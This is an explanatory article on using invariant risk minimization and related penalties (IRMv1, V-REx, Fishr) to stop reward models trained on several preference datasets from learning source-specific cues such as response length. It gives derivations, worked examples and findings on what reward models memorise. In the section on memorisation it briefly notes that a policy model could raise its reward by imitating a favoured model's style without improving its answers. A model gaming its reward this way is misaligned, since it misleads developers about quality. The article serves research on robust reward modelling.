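# Invariant risk minimization across preference datasets and data sources for reward models

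## Reward models, preference datasets and the idea of an invariant predictor

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score, higher for better responses. Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. People or another AI model compare pairs of responses, and the reward model learns to predict which one they chose. The language model is then trained to write responses that score well. The comparisons often come from several sources. One dataset may contain crowdworkers' choices between chatbot replies, another Reddit users' votes, and a third GPT-4's grades. A reward model can learn a pattern specific to one dataset, such as a preference for long answers, and then misjudge responses from a new source.

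Invariant risk minimization (IRM) is a training method that keeps data sources separate and aims to learn only the relations between input and label that are the same in every source. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed it for prediction problems in general in *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), and tried it on simulated data and coloured pictures of digits. For reward models, the practical question is whether it helps to treat each preference dataset, or each collection batch within one, as a separate "environment" and to penalise whatever predicts preference differently from one environment to the next.

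### How a reward model learns from pairs

People find it easier to pick the better of two responses than to grade one on an absolute scale, so most preference data consists of pairs. Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2024) describe a typical way of learning from these pairs in *RLHF Workflow*. They took an instruction-following language model with 8 billion parameters, replaced its last layer with a linear one that outputs a single number, and trained it for one pass over the data.

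The link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians have used for paired comparisons since 1952. Write $r(x,y)$ for the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. The model gives the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

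For a pair in the training data, the *margin* $m$ is the score of the preferred response minus the score of the rejected one. The *pairwise preference loss* is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m)$ is the probability the model assigns to the labeller's choice. A margin of zero gives a probability of 50% and a loss of 0.69. A margin of 2 gives 88% and a loss of 0.13, while a margin of −2 gives 12% and a loss of 2.13. The slope of the loss with respect to the margin is $\sigma(m) - 1$, which is close to zero for pairs the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, so the model learns mostly from pairs it ranks incorrectly or scores almost equally.

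The loss depends only on the difference between two scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves the probabilities, the loss and the ranking unchanged. The data therefore cannot fix the level of the scores for a prompt, so if a cooking answer scores 4 and a legal answer scores 1, that does not mean the cooking answer is better. For this reason, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) used score differences when they checked their models for gender bias in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

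The scale of the score differences can be tested against preference data. Doubling all scores turns a predicted 73% chance that one response is preferred into 88%, and the data can show which figure is right. Bai and colleagues plotted how often their models ranked pairs correctly against the gap in score. Models trained on helpfulness judgements alone followed the Bradley-Terry curve closely, while those trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness judgements were slightly underconfident. The effect is small, but it is relevant because IRMv1, the practical form of IRM, places its penalty on scale.

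### Three preference datasets

Research on reward models often uses three public datasets: HH-RLHF from the AI company Anthropic, the Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP), and UltraFeedback. The counts and lengths below come from Dong and colleagues and reflect their own filtering.

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Who or what chose | Pairs | Mean length in tokens, preferred / rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
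| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, in live chat | Anthropic's language models | Crowdworkers | 115,396 | 82 / 74 |
| SHP | Reddit posts | Reddit comments | Reddit voters | 93,301 | 174 / 89 |
| UltraFeedback | Six existing instruction datasets | Four models per prompt, from a pool of 17 | GPT-4 | 340,025 | 280 / 211 |

HH-RLHF combines several collections. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers chat with a model and choose between two replies at each turn. In one part, the workers asked for help and picked the more helpful reply, while in the other they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. Reward models trained mainly on one part did much worse than chance on the other. The models writing the replies also changed. The first batch, with 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons, used a single early model. For the second batch, with 52,000 helpfulness and 2,000 harmlessness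 comparisons, an early reward model picked the replies to show, most often the best of 16 candidates. The last 22,000 comparisons, all on helpfulness, used RLHF models that Anthropic updated roughly weekly for about five weeks. The crowdworker pool shifted during collection as well. Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time.

According to Stanford's dataset card, SHP's builders inferred preferences from votes on comments in 18 Reddit forums, on subjects from baking to legal advice, rather than having labellers compare comments side by side. Early comments collect more votes because more people see them, so a higher score alone is weak evidence of preference. A comment that was posted later than the other and still scored higher is better evidence, so the builders treated such pairs as preferences. Some noise remains because scores are public and a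 high score attracts further votes.

In *ULTRAFEEDBACK*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) replaced human labellers with GPT-4. They gathered 63,967 instructions, sampled four responses to each, and had GPT-4 grade all four together from 1 to 5 on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Comparing the grades then gives preference pairs. They also used both strong and weak models from the same family, so that a family's writing style would not become a shortcut for judging quality. They were trying to solve the same problem as IRM, but during data collection rather than training.

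The number of pairs depends heavily on preprocessing, so two experiments "on SHP" or "on HH-RLHF" may have used rather different data. SHP originally contained 385,563 pairs. Dong and colleagues kept only those where one comment had more than twice the score of the other, with at most five pairs per post, which left about a quarter. For HH-RLHF, the batches that Bai and colleagues list add up to about 162,000 comparisons, Cui and colleagues count 118,263 for the helpfulness part alone, and Stanford's card gives 91,000. UltraFeedback's total of 340,025 pairs, excluding ties, seems the most reliable, but it overstates how much independent data the dataset contains. The pairs come from fewer than 64,000 prompts with four responses each, and each response can appear in up to three pairs.

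All three collections are several years old, but newer ones have not made them obsolete. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent human datasets that developers have released for models are those in NVIDIA's HelpSteer series.

### Environments, risk and spurious cues

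An *environment* is a group of training data that the researcher treats as one distribution, and some relation should stay the same across environments. The obvious choice is to treat each dataset, such as HH-RLHF, SHP or UltraFeedback, as an environment, though a forum within SHP or a batch within HH-RLHF could also be one.

The *risk* of a model in an environment $e$, written $R^e$, is its average loss there. A reward model that gives every response a score of zero has a risk of 0.69 in every preference environment, so a competent model should have a risk below 0.69.

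*Pooled training*, also called empirical risk minimization (ERM), minimises the average loss over all sources together. Each source therefore counts in proportion to its size. When the three datasets are pooled at the sizes in the table, UltraFeedback supplies 62% of the pairs, so the reward model learns mostly to match GPT-4's judgments.

A *spurious cue* is a feature that predicts preference in some sources but is not what makes a response better. Length is the most commonly suspected one. In SHP the preferred comment is on average almost twice as long as the rejected one, in UltraFeedback about a third longer, and in HH-RLHF about 12% longer. In OpenOrca, a smaller dataset judged by GPT-4 that Dong and colleagues also processed, preferred responses are shorter, averaging 165 tokens against 261 for rejected ones. A reward model that had learned from SHP to prefer longer responses would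 do badly on OpenOrca. These averages do not show how often the longer response wins. Length is also not always spurious, since a long answer to an engineering question may be long because it explains more. Whether to call a cue spurious therefore depends on a judgement about what the labels are supposed to measure.

The length cue points the same way in the three main datasets and differs only in strength. Arjovsky and colleagues illustrate IRM with a similar case, in which 80% of the cows in one set of photographs stand on green pasture, and 90% in a set from another country. A classifier trained on the merged photographs may well rely on green grass to recognise cows. If the two sets are kept apart, the change from 80% to 90% shows that the link between cows and grass depends on how the photographs were collected. Shuffling the data, which is standard practice, destroys this information.

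*Out-of-distribution preference accuracy* is the share of pairs that a reward model ranks correctly in a source it did not train on. Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) measured it in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* with Gemma-2B, a small open model from Google. After training on UltraFeedback, their reward model ranked 77.7% of held-out UltraFeedback pairs correctly, but only 58.0% of HH-RLHF pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Part of this 20-point fall occurred because HH-RLHF is a harder test. The same model reached only 70.4% on HH-RLHF even when trained on it, about 12 points more than when trained on UltraFeedback. Nectar, which Lin and colleagues also count as out-of-distribution, takes some of its prompts from HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback, and this overlap can make it an easier test than a fully separate source.

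### The invariant predictor

IRM splits a predictor into two parts. A *representation* $\Phi$ turns the input into features, and a final layer $w$ turns the features into a prediction. In a reward model, $\Phi$ is the body of the language model and $w$ is the linear layer that produces the score. The predictor is *invariant* if, given the features, the same $w$ is optimal in every environment. Suppose an engineer froze the body of the reward model and refitted the last layer on SHP alone, then on UltraFeedback alone. If the features elicit an invariant predictor, one setting of that layer is optimal for both datasets. If one feature is length, the refitted weights will probably differ, because length predicts preference more strongly in SHP.

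Arjovsky and colleagues write the search for such features as a constrained optimisation. With the training environments numbered from 1 to $n$, and $v$ standing for any alternative final layer, it amounts to:

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w} \ \sum_{e=1}^{n} R^e(w \circ \Phi) \quad \text{such that} \quad R^e(w \circ \Phi) \le R^e(v \circ \Phi) \ \text{ for every } v \text{ and each } e = 1, \dots, n.$$

The first part is close to ordinary pooled training, except that each environment counts equally regardless of size. The second part, which is new, excludes any features for which a different final layer would give lower risk in some environment. Both parts are necessary, because a reward model that scores everything zero satisfies the constraint but is useless, and only minimising the risk rules it out.

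An example from the same paper shows what the constraint removes. A quantity $X_1$ causes $Y$, and $Y$ causes $X_2$. The variance of $X_1$, and of the noise in $Y$, is 10 in one environment and 20 in the other. A regression of $Y$ on $X_1$ alone gives a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A regression on both variables fits better, but its weight on $X_2$ is 0.91 in the first environment and 0.95 in the second. A new environment might set $X_2$ to a million regardless of $Y$, and every predictor that gives $X_2$ weight would then fail. The regression on $X_1$ alone is the invariant predictor, and it would still work.

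The aim is therefore low risk in the *worst* environment that might turn up, which can mean worse predictions in other environments. Gu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Computational Limits in Pursuing Invariant Causal Prediction and Invariance-Guided Regularization*, return to the cow example and suppose that the background matches the animal in 95% of one environment's pictures and 70% of another's. An invariant predictor ignores the background, which is right if the next environment reverses the pattern but wastes information if the background still matches more often than not.

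*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) compares IRM with pooled training under different kinds of shift. If the sources differ only in their inputs, while the probability of each label given the full input stays fixed, both methods converge on the same answer as data grows, and neither has a clear advantage with limited data. For preferences, this would mean that SHP and HH-RLHF contain different prompts and responses, but their labellers would make the same choice on the same pair. The methods give different results when a third factor links a cue to the label, even though the cue is not a reason for the label. On Reddit, for instance, a commenter's reputation might attract votes and also be associated with a certain writing style. In the linear and polynomial models studied, pooled training then stays biased however much data it has, while IRM can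 come close to the right answer.

The problem is hard to solve exactly, partly because one optimisation sits inside another. Checking whether a candidate $\Phi$ is admissible requires finding the best final layer for each environment, and those layers change whenever $\Phi$ does. When $\Phi$ is a language model, they must be refitted at every training step. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (Ahuja, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2020) avoids this nesting by giving each environment its own final layer and using the average of the layers as the predictor. The layers are improved in turn, each for its own environment. Under mild conditions, the stable outcomes of this game are exactly the invariant predictors, but this does not guarantee that the alternating updates will reach a good one.

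Finding an invariant predictor would still be hard without the nesting. Gu and colleagues studied about the simplest version of the problem, with two environments, a linear predictor, and exactly known variances and covariances, so there is no sampling error. They proved that it is NP-hard to decide whether any subset of the variables gives the same non-zero best predictor in both environments. This means that a fast general method would also solve a large class of problems for which computer scientists believe no fast method exists. With 40 variables, there are about a trillion subsets to try. The result concerns the worst case and a fixed list of variables, whereas a reward model learns its own features, so it does not imply that any particular training run will fail. But it does mean that more preference data will not by itself make the search easy, and that practical methods must either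 assume something extra about the data or settle for an approximation. IRMv1, V-REx and gradient matching are approximations that add a penalty to the pooled loss for some measurable disagreement between environments.

A developer with several preference sources can take one of three approaches. The first is to use IRM or a related penalty to learn only what is stable across the sources. The second is to pool the sources and focus on tuning an ordinary reward model well. The third is to train a reward model that represents the differences between sources, on the view that they arise because labellers reward different things.

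## Invariance penalties written for a pairwise preference loss

IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr each add a term to the training loss that grows when some quantity differs between environments. They were originally tested mainly on image classification, but they carry over to preference data with little change because ranking a pair is a two-way classification in which the margin $m$ replaces the classifier's output. In the formulas below, each source is one environment.

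### IRMv1 as a test of scale

IRM's exact constraint requires that refitting the final layer to any one source would not lower the risk on that source. Arjovsky and colleagues found that the distance between the shared final layer and the best layer for each source makes a poor penalty. As the features depend less on a spurious cue, refitting puts an ever larger weight on that cue to compensate. The penalty therefore jumps at the invariant predictor instead of falling smoothly to zero.

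IRMv1 uses a slope instead. It treats the whole network as the representation, multiplies the output by a number $w$, and measures how quickly each environment's risk would change if $w$ moved away from 1. A slope of zero means that a small change of scale would not reduce the risk in that environment. For linear predictors with convex losses, Arjovsky and colleagues proved that the slope is zero in every environment if and only if the predictor can be split into features and a final layer that is optimal for those features in every environment. They did not prove this for neural networks.

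In a reward model, multiplying the scores by $w$ multiplies every margin by $w$. The loss on a pair becomes $-\log\sigma(wm)$, and its slope at $w=1$ is $m(\sigma(m)-1)$. Averaging over the $N_e$ pairs of source $e$ gives the slope $D^e$, and IRMv1 adds its square to the risk:

$$D^e = \frac{1}{N_e}\sum_{i=1}^{N_e} m_i\big(\sigma(m_i)-1\big), \qquad \text{objective} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n}\Big[R^e + \lambda\,(D^e)^2\Big].$$

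The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. At $\lambda = 0$ the objective is pooled training with equal weight on each source.

Suppose the model relies on a single cue, such as length, and always favours the longer response by a margin of $m$. If the cue agrees with the label in a fraction $q$ of a source's pairs, those pairs have margin $m$ and the others have margin $-m$. The slope is then

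$$D = q\,m\big(\sigma(m)-1\big) + (1-q)\,m\,\sigma(m) = m\big(\sigma(m)-q\big).$$

Here $\sigma(m)$ is the model's confidence and $q$ is how often it is right, so the slope is zero when the two match. IRMv1 is therefore a calibration condition. If the model predicts preferences from length with 85% confidence, it is overconfident in a source where those predictions are right 80% of the time and underconfident in one where they are right 90% of the time. Only a zero margin makes both slopes zero, and the ordinary loss rules out a zero margin.

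The condition is much weaker than full calibration because it produces one number per source. For example, a model might be 75% confident on every pair but right on 85% of cooking questions and 65% of legal ones. If the source contains equal numbers of each, the slope is zero because the model's errors in the two subjects cancel.

Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, used the same connection to test whether IRM methods achieve invariance. The original definition requires only that a given output corresponds to the same outcome probability in every environment, so a model that is overconfident by ten points everywhere is still invariant. They therefore measured how much calibration error varied between environments for IRMv1 and four related methods. It varied least for a variant that adds a penalty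 on the variance of the features. This suggests that a calibration penalty on the training sources does not guarantee the most consistent calibration on other sources.

### V-REx and Fishr in the same notation

V-REx comes from Krueger, Caballero and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*. It replaces the squared slopes with the variance of the risks:

$$\text{objective} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n} R^e + \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}\big(R^1,\dots,R^n\big).$$

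Krueger and colleagues sum the risks in the first term. With two sources, a sum gives the ordinary loss twice the weight that an average would, so keeping the same trade-off requires doubling $\lambda$. Published penalty strengths are therefore not comparable without checking whether each paper sums or averages the risks.

For a one-cue model, the risk in source $e$ is $\log(1+e^{-m}) + (1-q_e)m$. Two sources therefore differ in risk by $m$ times the difference in how often the cue is right. Writing $\bar q$ for the average of $q_e$ across sources, the two penalties are

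$$\text{V-REx: } m^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_e), \qquad \text{IRMv1: } m^2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_e) + m^2\big(\sigma(m)-\bar q\big)^2.$$

Both penalise a cue whose reliability varies. IRMv1 also penalises a model that is miscalibrated on average.

Fishr, a form of gradient matching, compares how much the loss gradients vary within each source. Ramé, Dancette and Cord (2022), in *Fishr*, compute a gradient for each training example, take the variance of each component within an environment, and penalise differences between these variances. To save memory, they usually do this only for the final layer. In a reward model, let $\delta_i$ be the features of the preferred response minus those of the rejected one. The final-layer gradient for pair $i$ is $(\sigma(m_i)-1)\,\delta_i$, and the penalty is

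$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e=1}^{n}\big\lVert v^e - \bar v\big\rVert^2, \qquad v^e = \mathrm{Var}_{i \in e}\big[(\sigma(m_i)-1)\,\delta_i\big],$$

where the variance is taken component by component and $\bar v$ is the average of the $v^e$.

Fishr loses its direct link to V-REx on pairwise data. Ramé and colleagues proved that, in a classifier, the part of the Fishr penalty due to the final layer's bias term matches mean squared errors across environments, which makes it a version of V-REx. In a reward model, a bias added to the score cancels when one score is subtracted from another, so its gradient is always zero.

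Fishr also has a loophole, which the one-cue model shows. If the cue is a feature that differs by $s$ between the two responses, the gradient variance is $s^2q(1-q)$, whatever the margin. A network could halve the feature and double the final weight on it, which would leave the scores unchanged but reduce the penalty by a factor of 16. Arjovsky and colleagues closed a similar loophole in IRMv1 by fixing $w$ at 1. For Fishr, weight decay or a normalisation layer would have to limit this rescaling.

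### A worked example with length and quality

In this example, sources A and B are the same size. A quality cue agrees with the label in 75% of pairs in both sources, while a length cue agrees in 90% of pairs in A and 80% in B. A model that can use only one of these cues reaches the following values after pooled training. The values in the Fishr column are for a feature of size 1.

| Cue | Margin | Loss in A | Loss in B | Average loss | IRMv1 penalty | V-REx penalty | Fishr penalty |
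|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 1.099 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0.562 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Length | 1.735 | 0.336 | 0.509 | 0.423 | 0.0075 | 0.0075 | 0.0012 |

Pooled training picks length because it has the lower average loss. In a new source where length agrees with the label 10% of the time, this model ranks 10% of pairs correctly. Allowing the model to use both cues would not help if the cues err independently, because the best pooled model adds their margins, and length outweighs quality whenever they disagree.

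With the margins fixed, the penalty must offset a loss difference of 0.14, so $\lambda$ has to exceed about 19 (0.14/0.0075) before the quality cue gives the lower total. If the model can adjust its margin, the switch happens at about 19.5 under IRMv1 but not until about 45 under V-REx. The V-REx penalty shrinks with the square of the margin, so the model can keep using length with less confidence, down to a margin of about 0.75. IRMv1 would penalize such a model for being underconfident in both sources.

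The numbers mirror Coloured MNIST, which Arjovsky and colleagues devised. The task is to tell whether a handwritten digit is below 5, with 25% of labels flipped. Colour agrees with the label 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments and 10% of the time in the test environment. A model trained on the pooled environments reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRMv1 reached 70.8% in training and 66.9% in the test, close to the 73.0% test accuracy of a model given only grey digits.

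Krueger and colleagues kept the IRMv1 settings, replaced only the penalty with V-REx, and got 68.7%. Ramé and colleagues did the same with last-layer Fishr and got 69.5%. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that some results in their comparison depended on tuning with the test set. The figures therefore show that a suitable $\lambda$ exists, but finding it from training data alone is harder.

### Estimating the penalties during training

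Reward models train on small batches of pairs, and the square of a noisy batch average tends to overestimate the square of the true average. For the quality cue at its best margin, the slope is −0.27 on a pair where the cue is right and 0.82 where it is wrong, and these slopes average to zero over the whole source. In random batches of 32 pairs, however, the squared average slope has an expected value of 0.0071, nearly as much as the true penalty on length. Simply squaring the batch average would therefore penalise the stable cue for sampling noise.

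Arjovsky and colleagues avoid this bias by splitting each batch in two and multiplying the average slopes of the two halves. Because the halves are independent, the expected product is the square of the true slope. The product is still noisy and can be negative. With two halves of 16 pairs, its standard deviation for the quality cue is 0.014, about twice the penalty that distinguishes length from quality, so the difference between the cues becomes clear only over many steps. In UltraFeedback, where one response can appear in several pairs, the split should keep all pairs from a prompt in the same half, or the halves will not be independent.

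V-REx has the same bias because chance differences between batches count as differences in risk. In the example, with 32 pairs per source, this bias would add about 0.0035 to the penalty on quality. Fishr needs a variance for every final-layer weight, which is harder to estimate from a small batch. Ramé and colleagues smooth these variances with a moving average over training steps.

The extra computation is modest. On an image task with 14,343 final-layer weights, last-layer Fishr increased memory use by 0.2% and training time by 2.7%. With 706,905 weights, the increases were 7.0% and 6.5%. A reward model's final layer produces one number and typically has only a few thousand weights. A pairwise implementation can use the formulas above to compute the IRMv1 slope and the Fishr gradients from the margins and features it already has. The larger practical difficulty is that every batch must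 contain enough pairs from every source.

Another choice is when to apply the penalty at full strength. In the Coloured MNIST experiments, the penalty stayed weak until epoch 190 and then rose sharply, so that the network could first learn useful features. A reward model trained in a single pass, like that of Dong and colleagues, sees each pair only once, so the full penalty would never apply to the pairs used for warm-up.

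### When the model fits every training pair

All three penalties rely on the model's errors to detect a cue, but a large network can eliminate its training errors while still using the cue. In the example, it could rank most pairs by length and memorise the exceptions, which make up 10% of A and 20% of B. Every margin would then be large and positive. With a margin of 6 on every pair, the loss would be 0.0025 and the IRMv1 penalty about 0.0002, compared with 0.0075 before. The two sources would have equal risk, so the V-REx penalty would be zero. The Fishr gradients contain the factor $\sigma(m)-1$, so they would also shrink towards zero. On a new source, where it has memorised no exceptions, the model would still rank pairs by length.

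Yoshida and Naganuma mention a related weakness, that IRMv1 may overfit the training environments when data is scarce. A Bayesian variant of IRM is meant to reduce this overfitting by averaging over plausible final layers instead of using a single estimate.

Arjovsky and colleagues partly defend fitting the training data perfectly. If some predictor makes no errors in any environment, then reaching zero training error is a step towards finding it, although finding it may take data from many environments. Preference labels are too noisy for such a predictor to exist, so a model that reproduces every choice has almost certainly memorised some noise.

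Training for one pass gives some protection against the penalty falling to near zero only because the model has fitted the labels. Each pair enters the penalty before the model has trained on it, so the slope reflects errors on new data. The protection is weaker when prompts or responses recur, as in UltraFeedback, and it disappears over repeated passes. A developer can check for the problem by computing the penalty on held-out pairs from the same sources. If the penalty is near zero in training but not on the held-out pairs, the model has fitted the labels without becoming invariant.

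### Closing the gap by worsening the better source

V-REx has a second problem, which does not depend on memorisation. With two sources, the gradient of its penalty is

$$\nabla\,\mathrm{Var}(R^1,R^2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(R^1-R^2)\,(\nabla R^1-\nabla R^2).$$

If source 1 has the lower risk, a step against this gradient lowers the risk in source 2 and raises it in source 1. When the ordinary loss is added, the usual weight on source 1 is multiplied by $1-\lambda(R^2-R^1)$ and the weight on source 2 by $1+\lambda(R^2-R^1)$. In the length example the gap is 0.173, so the weight on A turns negative once $\lambda$ passes 5.8, and training then increases the loss on A. At $\lambda = 19$ the multipliers are −2.3 and 4.3.

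Krueger and colleagues regard this as necessary. A's low loss comes from the length cue, and switching the model to quality raises that loss from 0.336 to 0.562. But a source can also have a low loss for good reasons, such as clearer differences between its responses or less label noise, and V-REx treats both cases alike. IRMv1 does not compare risks between sources, so it does not penalize a source of easy pairs if the model is calibrated on it.

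The experiments by Krueger and colleagues reflect this difference. On simulated data where the noise varied between environments, IRM succeeded and V-REx did poorly, though V-REx did better when the inputs varied too. V-REx also beat IRM on three versions of Coloured MNIST, in which the environments contained different proportions of classes, digits or shades of colour. Krueger and colleagues then tried 340 random settings for each level of imbalance. Under strong imbalance, no IRM setting beat chance, and V-REx did so in only 4.4%, 23.7% and 2.0% of trials for the three versions, respectively. Preference sources differ in both their inputs and their noise, so these results do not favour either penalty overall.

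Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Context-Invariant Safety Alignment for Large Language Models*, propose a repair for the symmetric gradient. They choose one trusted environment as a reference and penalise only the distance of the others from it:

$$\sum_{e \neq \text{ref}} \big(R^e - \mathrm{sg}[R^{\text{ref}}]\big)^2.$$

The stop-gradient operator $\mathrm{sg}$ treats the reference risk as a constant when computing the update. Each term then has the gradient $2(R^e - R^{\text{ref}})\nabla R^e$, with no component that directly raises the reference risk. The reference risk can still rise as a side effect, because all sources share the network's parameters. If another source has a lower risk than the reference, the penalty still pushes that source's risk up.

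Wang, Yao and colleagues designed this method for training the language model that writes responses. Their environments are different versions of the same task, some of which a program can check automatically. The algebra also works for reward models, where it is simpler because the pairwise loss can be differentiated directly, without an estimate from sampled responses. But the reasons for expecting equal risks do not apply to reward models. HH-RLHF, for instance, is harder to predict than UltraFeedback, even for a model trained on HH-RLHF. Using HH-RLHF as the reference would probably make the model worse on UltraFeedback, while using UltraFeedback as the reference would push the model to fit noise in HH-RLHF.

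The choice of reference also decides whether the penalty removes the length cue, because the repair protects whatever the model has learned from the trusted source, including shortcuts. If A is the trusted source, the penalty acts only on B, whose risk is higher, and in effect gives B more weight. Length correctly predicts the preference in 80% of B's pairs and quality in 75%, so the model still relies on length. If B is the trusted source, the penalty raises the loss on A and can steer the model away from length.

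### How each penalty suppresses a cue

Raising $\lambda$ might remove a cue completely at some point, or only weaken it. Wang, He and Cui (2026), in *From Objectives to What Models Learn*, studied this with Landau theory, which physicists use to describe how order such as magnetism appears in a material. In their simplest model, the network learns a cue through the product of two weights, one that lets the feature in and one that connects it to the output. The product $\beta$ is the cue's influence. For squared loss, they derived its final size exactly:

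$$|\beta| = \frac{\max\big(0,\ |a|-\sqrt{\mu(\mu+\lambda_2\gamma)}\big)}{c+\lambda_4\gamma}.$$

Here $a$ is how strongly the cue predicts the label, $\gamma$ is how much it varies between environments, $\mu$ is the weight decay and $c$ is the curvature of the loss. The penalties with strengths $\lambda_2$ and $\lambda_4$ grow with the second and fourth powers of the weights. A large enough finite $\lambda_2$ brings the numerator to zero and removes the cue, whereas raising $\lambda_4$ only enlarges the denominator, which weakens the cue without removing it.

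The lowest-order terms of the IRMv1, V-REx and Fishr penalties are fourth order in a cue's weights. While those weights are tiny, the penalties are negligible compared with the ordinary loss, so they cannot stop the model from starting to use the cue. Penalties that match the average features of each environment can stop it, because their lowest-order terms are second order. This result for small weights also holds for the logistic loss, although the exact formula does not.

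The three penalties differ once the cue has grown. Wang, He and Cui predict steady shrinkage under Fishr and V-REx, and possible sudden drops under IRMv1. The length example behaves this way if length is the only cue. Under V-REx the best margin falls smoothly, from 1.73 without a penalty to 0.83 at $\lambda = 37$ and 0.07 at $\lambda = 1{,}000$. Under IRMv1 it stays near 1.65 until $\lambda$ reaches about 37 and then drops to 0.04. Training may not make that jump, because the total loss is much higher at margins between the two values.

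For V-REx, the fourth-power result assumes that the sources have equal risk before the model uses the cue. This holds for a preference model that scores everything zero, but may not hold once the model has learned to judge quality. Suppose the remaining loss is higher in one source and length is also a stronger cue there. Using length then narrows the gap between the risks, so V-REx initially favours the shortcut. The expansion by Wang, He and Cui contains a term with this effect.

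Another test of the penalties used handwritten digits with a bright marker in one corner. The marker predicted the label in four training environments, and this relationship reversed in the test. The table gives the marker's remaining influence relative to pooled training and two ranking accuracy scores (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing. The digit score measures how well the model recognises digits when the marker carries no information.

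| Digits in the four environments | Training | $\lambda$ | Marker influence | Digit AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Pooled | 0 | 100% | 0.977 | 0.215 |
| Identical | V-REx | 30,000 | 0.6% | 0.974 | 0.735 |
| Identical | Fishr | 30,000,000 | 0.8% | 0.978 | 0.735 |
| Different | Pooled | 0 | 100% | 0.977 | 0.217 |
| Different | V-REx | 1,000 | 8.8% | 0.961 | 0.545 |
| Different | Fishr | 1,000,000 | 15.0% | 0.967 | 0.552 |
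| Different | Fishr | 10,000,000 | 1.3% | 0.914 | 0.543 |

When every environment contained the same digits, V-REx and Fishr almost eliminated the marker's influence with little or no harm to digit recognition, while IRMv1 damaged digit recognition earlier. When each environment contained different digits, the penalties recovered much less test performance. Making the Fishr penalty ten times stronger removed most of the marker's remaining influence, but it worsened digit recognition and did not improve the test score. The environments with different digits also had only a quarter as many images each, so the experiment does not separate the effect of different content from that of less data. Preference datasets are closer to this second setting, because they differ in content as well as in how strongly length predicts the label.

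## The case for learning only what is stable across sources

An invariance penalty is worth using only if reward models learn cues specific to one source. The case for it is that reward models do learn such cues, and that a language model trained to earn high rewards will exploit them. Comparing sources can reveal these cues when more pairs from the same source would not, and developers usually know which source each pair came from.

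### What reward models memorise

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, studied reward models trained on two datasets of human preferences. PRISM has 57,900 pairs from about 1,400 users, who chatted with 21 language models and scored each response from 1 to 100. Community, a balanced English-language subset of the Community Alignment dataset, has 137,000 pairs from about 770 users, who picked the best of four responses from one model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), the dataset's creators sampled responses that differed from one another because a model's default responses are too alike to reveal what different people prefer.

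Verhoeven and colleagues trained 25 reward models on each dataset, leaving out about a fifth of the users each time, so every pair was in the training data of 20 models and absent from that of the other five. A pair's *counterfactual memorisation* measures how much better models fit the user's choice when they have trained on that pair. It is the average probability that the 20 models assign to the choice minus the average for the other five. If those averages are 90% and 50%, the score is 0.4.

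To find out what drives memorisation, the team described each response by 84 features, including its length, emotion and politeness, and whether it refused the request or flattered the user. They added facts from the datasets' records, such as which model wrote the response and how much education the user had. A small neural network predicted each pair's memorisation score from this information, explaining 39% of the variation in PRISM and about a third in Community. The table shows the average size of each group of features' contribution to the predictions. Larger numbers mean more influence within a dataset.

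| Feature group | PRISM | Community |
|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote each response | 0.45 | one model only |
| How strongly users preferred the chosen response | 0.25 | 0.47 |
| Length and complexity | 0.20 | 0.11 |
| Behaviours such as complying or refusing | 0.13 | 0.04 |
| Emotion | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| User background | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| Flattery and similar behaviour | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The strongest influence in PRISM was the identity of the models that wrote the responses. The reward models never saw these models' names, so they could only have recognised them by style. Their ranking of the 21 models closely matched the users' ranking. When a user had rejected a response from a usually popular model, the reward models did much worse on unseen pairs but only moderately worse on training pairs. They had learned to favour certain models' styles and had memorised the exceptions.

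A preference pair from PRISM, quoted in the statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows how a reward model could learn to favour a particular model's style. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL, an older Google model, answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, which was correct, longer, more cautious and in GPT-4's style. One pair cannot show which of these differences mattered. Favouring a popular model's style works within PRISM as long as the popular models give better answers, but it fails in RLHF, where a single language model writes all the responses and could raise its score by imitating that style without improving its answers.

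In Community, user background had the second-largest influence, mainly because the reward models did badly on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these users did not differ from the rest in English proficiency or topics discussed. However, almost all of these less educated users came from a second recruitment wave, which targeted such people and supplied 13% of all users.

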